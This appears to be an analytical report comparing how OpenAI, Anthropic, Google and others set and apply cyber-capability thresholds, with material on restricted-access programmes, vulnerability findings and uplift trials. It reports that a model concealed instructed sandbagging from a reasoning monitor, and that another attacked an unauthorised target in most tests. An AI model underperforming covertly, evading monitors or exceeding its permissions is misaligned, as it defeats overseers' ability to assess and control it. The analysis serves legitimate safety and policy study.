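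OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the Critical threshold more loosely than the definition does. It describes a Critical model as one that can exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", but omits the requirements that the systems be critical and that the exploits cover all severity levels.

OpenAI's rating of another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, makes the boundary between High and Critical harder to locate. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published three days after the first warning about Astra, rated this specialist model High. OpenAI had already used it to find two V8 zero-days that worked together, three critical flaws in a popular database, a chain of flaws that let an untrusted app gain greater control of a phone, and more than 400 flaws in the core of an operating system. These findings cover about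 as many kinds of software as Astra's. GPT-5.6-Cyber may have needed more human direction than Astra or been unable to turn as many flaws into complete exploits, but OpenAI said only that the model's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were too small to reach Critical.

The published evidence shows that Astra can break several hardened systems, which is slightly less than the definition of Critical requires. Rating it Critical was still the right decision. If the rating was too high, it caused some delay and inconvenience, but a rating that was too low could have left a model with these abilities with weaker security and fewer limits on its use.

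### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused some of its work because of the Hugging Face incident and some because of Astra. Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then gradually restored these abilities. It also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Together, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the later Astra announcement show that this suspension lasted two weeks and covered some of Astra's training.

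In response to the warning of 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

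*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's framework committed it to halting development until it had specified a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) understated this requirement, reporting that the company had to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

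OpenAI does not appear to have published such a standard before the release. On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as already under way. But the 1 September announcement and the system card applied the 2025 definitions. The 2025 framework has a long appendix on safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards from training to deployment, appeared in November, eleven weeks after Astra's release.

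There is a reasonable case that OpenAI kept its promise anyway. It had committed to specify a standard, which it could do without publishing it. By 18 August OpenAI had set stricter requirements for Astra, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever the model used tools, and work that did not meet them had to wait. The company could also argue that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and that it complied without having to stop anything because the safeguards were ready by then.

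Even so, OpenAI wrote the requirements when it already had a model that needed to meet them. A company has less opportunity to fit a standard to a product it wants to release if it sets the standard in advance. Outsiders also cannot check how demanding the requirements were, because the full report on Astra's safeguards is internal and the system card contains only a summary.

OpenAI's stated test for releasing Astra was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This phrase could apply to any level of danger, and it is unclear how much assurance would be enough, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, Forlini said it was difficult to tell whether the new protections were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident.

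### How good the safeguards were

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of these prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate systems to screen conversations and block dangerous answers. Four outside firms tested the combined defences and found no serious way around them, but OpenAI's own searches found some, which it says it has addressed.

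Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI tested whether the models would attack a system they had no permission to touch. OpenAI gave them very difficult exploit-writing tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure. It reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI introduced a system for work inside the company that monitors the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

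Astra's reasoning is a less dependable guide to its behaviour than that of earlier models. When AISI told models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra obeyed in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. OpenAI then instructed the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that saw only their reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra.

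OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect an attempt by Astra to underperform covertly. A model that hid its abilities could therefore be rated below a capability threshold it had reached. Astra hid its abilities only when instructed to, and it already has the highest cyber rating, so the danger is greater with later models and in other categories of risk.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

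OpenAI can relax its requirements under a marginal-risk clause if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

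The clause makes most sense for open-weight models. If a rival released one as capable as Astra, keeping Astra's restrictions would do little to stop attackers but would still block the work of defenders who relied on Astra.

A second poorly protected model can add to the danger even if the first is already available. It may be cheaper or better at certain attacks, and some attackers may lack the hardware to run an open-weight model themselves. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is also weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempted misuse and the rival's stopped 30%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 31% and still meet the requirement. The only other constraint would be OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk, which it would be making while losing customers to a less restrictive product.

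The clause also reintroduces a form of sliding baseline, which the net-new criterion avoids by using a fixed date. The duties attached to the threshold can shrink as other companies become less careful, even though the threshold itself stays fixed. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced Astra's release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have been a poor reason to invoke it, because Anthropic had restricted access to that model.

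### Access for defenders

OpenAI gives vetted defenders more freedom through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and testing patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, including writing exploits. Applicants must verify their identity and accept limits on how they use the models, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September 2026, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

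In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed a much larger share of requests with trusted access than with ordinary access. Suppose the makers of Tern, the hypothetical document reader, have found the crash and want to know whether an attacker could exploit it. They could ask Astra to build a demonstration exploit. Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For requests to simulate an attack on a system with its owner's permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

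Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95%. A researcher whose legitimate work involves such tasks therefore needs Red.

Defenders had complained about refusals before Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more trouble at first than it intended in the long run. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with Blue access to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

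False alarms can also interrupt people whose work is unrelated to security, especially if they leave an agent running for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software starts through OpenAI's API stops.

The burden is likely to be heaviest for small organisations. A security company can assign someone to complete the application and manage the keys, whereas a volunteer who maintains a program like Tern may not know the scheme exists. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits, but these groups still need people who know how to use the tools.

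On 5 November OpenAI introduced a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model can find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

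Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's results. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. OpenAI says Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

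GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are both rated Critical, but anyone can use Astra with its restrictions in place, while GPT-6 Cyber is available only to Daybreak Red customers. The rating requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, and the company decides for each model whether those should include limiting who can use it.

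## Anthropic: Mythos Preview held back outside its formal policy

On 7 April 2026, five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organisations access for defensive security work and did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction because it contained no capability threshold for cyber.

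### Cyber in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It mentioned cyberattacks only in a tentative sketch of a later danger level, as one of the areas where AI might become the main source of national security risk.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, and put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to investigate. Anthropic agreed to consult experts about models that could automate sophisticated attacks and to consider releasing them in tiers or phases, but the policy set no level of cyber capability at which the company had to add safeguards.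 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this arrangement.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), no longer gives cyber even that place. Two of its four thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one models with the opportunity to sabotage important work, and one models that automate research. The policy may omit cyber because it covers only the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

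Version 3.0 also changed what the thresholds commit Anthropic to. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning was that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones overtook them. Six weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos Preview on its own.

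Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could pause development or deployment even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The main text attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skills.

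The policy promises a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross it, so the policy did not require a delay, however large its lead in hacking. Three later revisions also left cyber out. The most recent, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

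### What Anthropic found in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method used to search for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test possible flaws. They started each copy of the model on a different file, taking first the files that the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

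One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers on a network acknowledge the ranges of data they have received. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could choose a start so far from the valid values that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated one number as both below one limit and above another. This made OpenBSD try to write to memory that did not exist, and it crashed. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

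The model also wrote exploits, including one that chained four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. So the model can help beginners as well as act autonomously. It did not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

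Firefox provides the clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. But Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

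According to the system card, the model in this test received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and made five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to run code that copied a secret file. If the 181 successes come from this set, the success rate was 72%.

The test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer. Almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. In total, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The 181 successes therefore show that the model was reliable once it had found a promising flaw, not that it could exploit 181 different flaws.

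More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched at the announcement, mostly because Anthropic had been searching for only a few weeks and had professional reviewers check the most serious flaws before it reported them to the software's makers. The reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, which led Anthropic to estimate that it had thousands more serious flaws. By late May, people had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for only 62%. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the April figure of 89% was probably optimistic.

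### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the access scheme of that name and lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, to secure their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It monitored their use for signs of attacks but did not block requests, even those for exploits.

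Those who find a flaw normally keep it confidential for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Anthropic followed this convention and at first also required a person to validate each flaw before telling the maintainers. This requirement protected maintainers from false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that anyone can easily prompt a model to report a flaw, but the maintainer has to spend time finding out whether it is real. In April Anthropic warned that it might have to relax the requirement. By 22 May it had done so for maintainers who asked, and had sent them 1,129 unvetted reports.

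According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published that day, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had gone more slowly after the discovery stage:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
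|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that only the model had rated. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog of unpatched flaws grew over the summer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported, across all severities, had been patched by 22 May. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of all those found. Another 2,096 had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers were fixing about 30 flaws a month, and at that rate would need almost six years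 to clear the 2,096. The real rate is probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of some unpatched flaws, which it can later use to prove that it held the details in April. The hashes cannot show how serious those flaws are or whether the thousands of others exist. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

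### Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users

Anthropic opened Glasswing to 150 more organisations on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

A week later Anthropic released its next model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and went first to Glasswing members. An Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

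Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to later Mythos models and to versions of Anthropic's other models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
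| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members moved to the top tier, for which Anthropic reviews new applicants with the US government. Every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page explains that Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

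The makers of Tern, the hypothetical document reader, can ask a public model to look for flaws in their own code. They need Defense Access if the model's safeguards stop them from checking whether a crash is exploitable, and Red Team Access if they want to develop attack tools. If a single volunteer maintained Tern, they could get only Defense Access, which still includes a Mythos model. Within six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations to accepting applications from individual researchers with a paid account and proof of identity.

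### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on three claims about timing.

Defenders need to start before attackers because they have to repair every usable flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If Anthropic had released the model on 7 April, both sides would have started on the same day, with thousands of unpatched flaws to find. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program malformed input until it crashes. They think the danger lies in the transition, when attackers could exploit old flaws faster than anyone can remove them.

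Mythos Preview makes the delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Given the public identifier of a known Linux flaw and a reference to the relevant code change, it built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

*Rivals will not match the capability too soon.* A head start helps little if another company releases an equally capable model without safeguards a week later. Anthropic never claimed a long lead, and wrote in April that such capabilities would soon spread. The ExploitGym results showed that OpenAI was close behind. But a rival that also restricts or monitors its model does not end the head start, which lasts until attackers get a comparable model that nobody controls.

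The argument works if that takes longer than patching. It probably did for Firefox's most serious flaws, because Mozilla could fix them itself. The argument is much weaker for volunteer projects if their backlog would take years to clear.

### Saxe's objections

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that limits on access make everyone less safe. He would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, where the developer can monitor use and respond quickly to abuse.

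He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can test the targeted software before release because they control it. Anthropic's figures partly support this. In three weeks, companies using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, far more than the open-source projects managed in months. The companies could move quickly because they were fixing their own code. If they can do this with a weaker model, giving Mythos Preview to only 50 organisations probably left many flaws unrepaired.

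Small maintainers had the most reason to complain. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, far less than its $100 million in credits. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but many would first have encountered Mythos Preview through a stream of reports about their code. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans.

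Wider access would not have solved the whole problem, though. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were short of time to write patches, and thousands of new users searching the same projects would have sent them more reports. Defenders' greater numbers help only if the people who can fix the flaws have time to do so.

Saxe also argues that restrictions achieve little because open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safety training and train it further for hacking. But a delay of a few months is roughly what Anthropic is arguing for, and large vendors can use that time well. Saxe's objection is harder to answer for volunteer projects, because a comparable open-weight model is likely to be released while most of their flaws remain unpatched.

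Cheaper models seem to be catching up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without Mythos Preview to use public models, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is any better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, since it fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. However, by then Mozilla was also using other models and had gained practice. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was much clearer on exploits, with 181 successes to two. The later division between Fable and Mythos therefore makes sense, because anyone can use a public model to search their own code while Anthropic restricts exploit development.

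Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can detect and block them. Yet some evidently do use them. He cites threat reports from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to show that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, and these reports are partly about misuse that the companies caught on their own services. His argument also depends on effective monitoring, and in May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

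Finally, Saxe observes that the predicted crisis has not happened, even though AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years. The comparison is imperfect because phishing was already cheap, whereas working browser exploits were rare and expensive. He was also writing in July, when Anthropic was still withholding its models' strongest cyber functions from the public, so the absence of a crisis is weak evidence about what would have happened if it had released them.

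On balance, the evidence supports a head start of some months for exploit development. It gives less support to the choice of recipients, because large companies got most of the early access although volunteer maintainers needed the most help.

### A written threshold or case-by-case judgement

Relying on judgement worked well for Anthropic in April. The company acted within weeks on a danger that its policy did not cover, and it was free to choose an unusual remedy, giving the owners of at-risk software access to the model. A threshold tied to a fixed test might have been out of date, since Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in the capture-the-flag benchmark that Anthropic ran. Anthropic had stopped committing to particular tests in 2024, partly because the best ones changed so often.

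A written threshold does not guarantee more caution, either. OpenAI had one and concluded that Astra had crossed it, then released the model to the public with safeguards two days later.

But outsiders cannot easily check a decision that follows no stated rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards. The new blocks may well have been good enough, but Anthropic had said only that it needed "far stronger" safeguards, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it. Anthropic could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without breaking its policy, and a company with less money or more competition might have done so.

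*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of breaking a rule in its written policy. When Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks. It did so in the system card on 7 April, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether their private use counted as deployment is debatable, and Anthropic revised its rules for these analyses in May. Critics could make the accusation only because Anthropic had written the duty down, and they had no equivalent rule to cite about cyber.

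Anthropic could adopt a cyber threshold without giving up much flexibility. For example, it could promise to restrict any model that reliably writes exploits for a current browser with all its defences switched on, until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. Until then, it could still decide case by case who should have access.

For now, Anthropic continues to rely on judgement. On 30 November it announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that others could use to measure that progress.

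## Google, Microsoft and others: thresholds for help given to attackers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each have a written cyber threshold, which Anthropic lacks. Their thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps a human attacker, whereas OpenAI's levels mostly describe what a model can do alone. None of the three companies specifies everything an evaluator needs to know to apply such a threshold: who gets the help, what they do with it, which targets they attack, and how well they would have done without the model.

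### Who gets help, and with what

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, called cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum collected the wording other companies were using in January 2026, and Jackson and colleagues give further details for Meta and Magic.

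| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Against which targets | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Anyone | High-impact attacks | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Low- to medium-skilled attackers | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example with new chains of zero-days | Any, including critical infrastructure | Not stated |
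| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled attackers, or well-resourced experts | Find and exploit major vulnerabilities (low-skilled), or carry out new strategies (experts) | Hardened targets, for experts only | Not stated |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled attackers, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Not stated | Publicly available research and tools |
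| Meta, Cyber 1 | Nobody, because the attack is automated | Take over a network from start to finish | Fully patched corporate networks | The price of black-market services, or the time needed |
| Magic, one of several conditions | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | Have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure | Not stated |

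Google's cyber threshold is the broadest, covering help to a state's hackers as well as to a teenager. Its equivalent for biological and chemical weapons covers only help to people with low to medium resources. Most other companies concentrate on people with little skill. The Forum notes that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception.

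Microsoft's High and Critical levels are hard to tell apart when the person being helped is a beginner. Helping a beginner discover a new chain of zero-days is an example of High, while helping one find and exploit "major vulnerabilities" is Critical. A new chain of zero-days in a popular browser would seem to fit both descriptions.

### One model, four verdicts

These differences matter a lot in the case of Tutor, the hypothetical model that coaches beginners but cannot finish an attack alone. Suppose Tutor can coach a beginner through both finding and exploiting the flaw in Tern, the hospitals' document reader.

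Tutor is Critical under Microsoft's wording, since a flaw that gives an attacker control of hospital computers is surely major. It falls short of Amazon's and Meta's thresholds because it automates nothing. Whether it meets Google's threshold would depend on facts outside the model. If 20 beginners a year used Tutor to attack hospitals, the expected harm might be modest, but with 20,000 it could be severe.

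The choice of baseline can also change whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, 2% of beginners might be able to write the exploit in a week with textbooks and a search engine, 20% with free chatbots, and 25% with Tutor. Tutor would then add 23 percentage points over Google's required baseline, a world without generative AI, but only five over Amazon's, which is publicly available tools (assuming that these include free chatbots). Amazon's threshold therefore becomes harder to cross whenever a better free model is released, while Google's is unaffected.

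Google does consider other companies' models later, when it decides whether a model over the threshold is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, Google can take into account that the added risk from its own release is "likely low". Tutor would still cross Google's threshold, but Google might release it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause can have the same effect.

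### Google's early warning

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level. It tests each new frontier model before the first external release, giving the model tools and computing power like those an attacker might add. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from that level, the plan may be to change the alert threshold.

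A model at the critical level needs stronger protection against theft. Before an external release, it also needs safeguards against misuse and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not require these safeguards for internal use. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a cyber model, because it expects automated defences to limit the damage if someone steals one.

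The framework leaves the decision to the "appropriate governance function". Google reviews the framework at least once a year. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, but not the critical level (ConductAtlas, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*). On 30 September 2026, Google withheld a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It first gave the model to selected security teams through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said Argon had already found a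 critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

The restriction alone does not show that Argon had reached the critical level. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although it had no cyber threshold. Google's framework allows a release to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the critical level.

### Measuring uplift with a trial

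Researchers can test an uplift threshold directly with a controlled trial if the participants resemble the attackers the threshold describes, such as complete beginners for Microsoft's Critical level or students with some training for Amazon's. They can compare participants with and without the model by how many finish the task, how many steps they complete or how long they take.

The comparison group has to match the threshold's baseline. For Google's threshold, the group should have no generative AI, while for Amazon's it should have whatever the public can already get, including open-weight models. The definition of Google's baseline is fixed, but the baseline may become harder to reproduce because researchers will struggle to find participants who have not already learned from a chatbot.

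The method has been used in biology. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a study that gave novices eight sets of tasks related to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. That figure can't be applied to hacking, which depends on different skills, but a cyber trial can use the same design.

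At least three trials have tested whether AI helps people hack. In 2024 Meta gave 62 of its employees, half of them novices, one challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with its Llama 3 model as well. The model made no significant difference, and because everyone worked without it first, any improvement could have come from practice. RAND's trial for AISI found gains that were mostly not statistically significant, whereas in the study by Yu and colleagues people with an AI agent scored more than twice as high as those without. The effect in that study may have been larger because an agent can carry out parts of the work, and because the tasks were different.

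Small trials can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 30% of 40 novices finish a task without a model, and 48% of another 40 finish it with one. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about minus 3 to plus 39 percentage points, so the researchers could not rule out that the model did not help. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many people.

The results also become outdated quickly, as RAND's did. The biology study tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, from the first half of 2025. A finding of large uplift remains useful because the next model is unlikely to help attackers less, but a finding of no uplift applies only to the model and tools tested. Yet a company would rely on that finding to release a new model without extra safeguards.

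### From uplift to expected losses

Even a perfect trial would leave out much of what determines the harm. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The attackers make 1,000 attempts and succeed 20 times, so the loss is $10 million a year. Then a new model attracts another 50 attackers, lets every attacker make 20 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 3%. The 150 attackers make 3,000 attempts and succeed 90 times, so the loss rises to $45 million a year, which is 4.5 times as much even though no single factor more than doubled.

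A trial could measure only the change in the success rate, and would probably fail to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, researchers would need almost 4,000 people in each group. Risk modelling instead estimates each factor separately and then combines the estimates.

Google uses a simple version based on cost. According to Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company studied several past high-impact attacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and then how far AI might reduce it. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on finding a zero-day. A model that met Magic's threshold, by making zero-days ten times cheaper to find, would bring the total down to $460,000, a little under half the original cost, because the attacker would still have to pay the other $400,000.

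In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) go further and estimate annual losses. They model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, using the same four factors as the example above: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimate each scenario's losses without AI, using incident data and case studies that mostly predate attackers' widespread use of AI.

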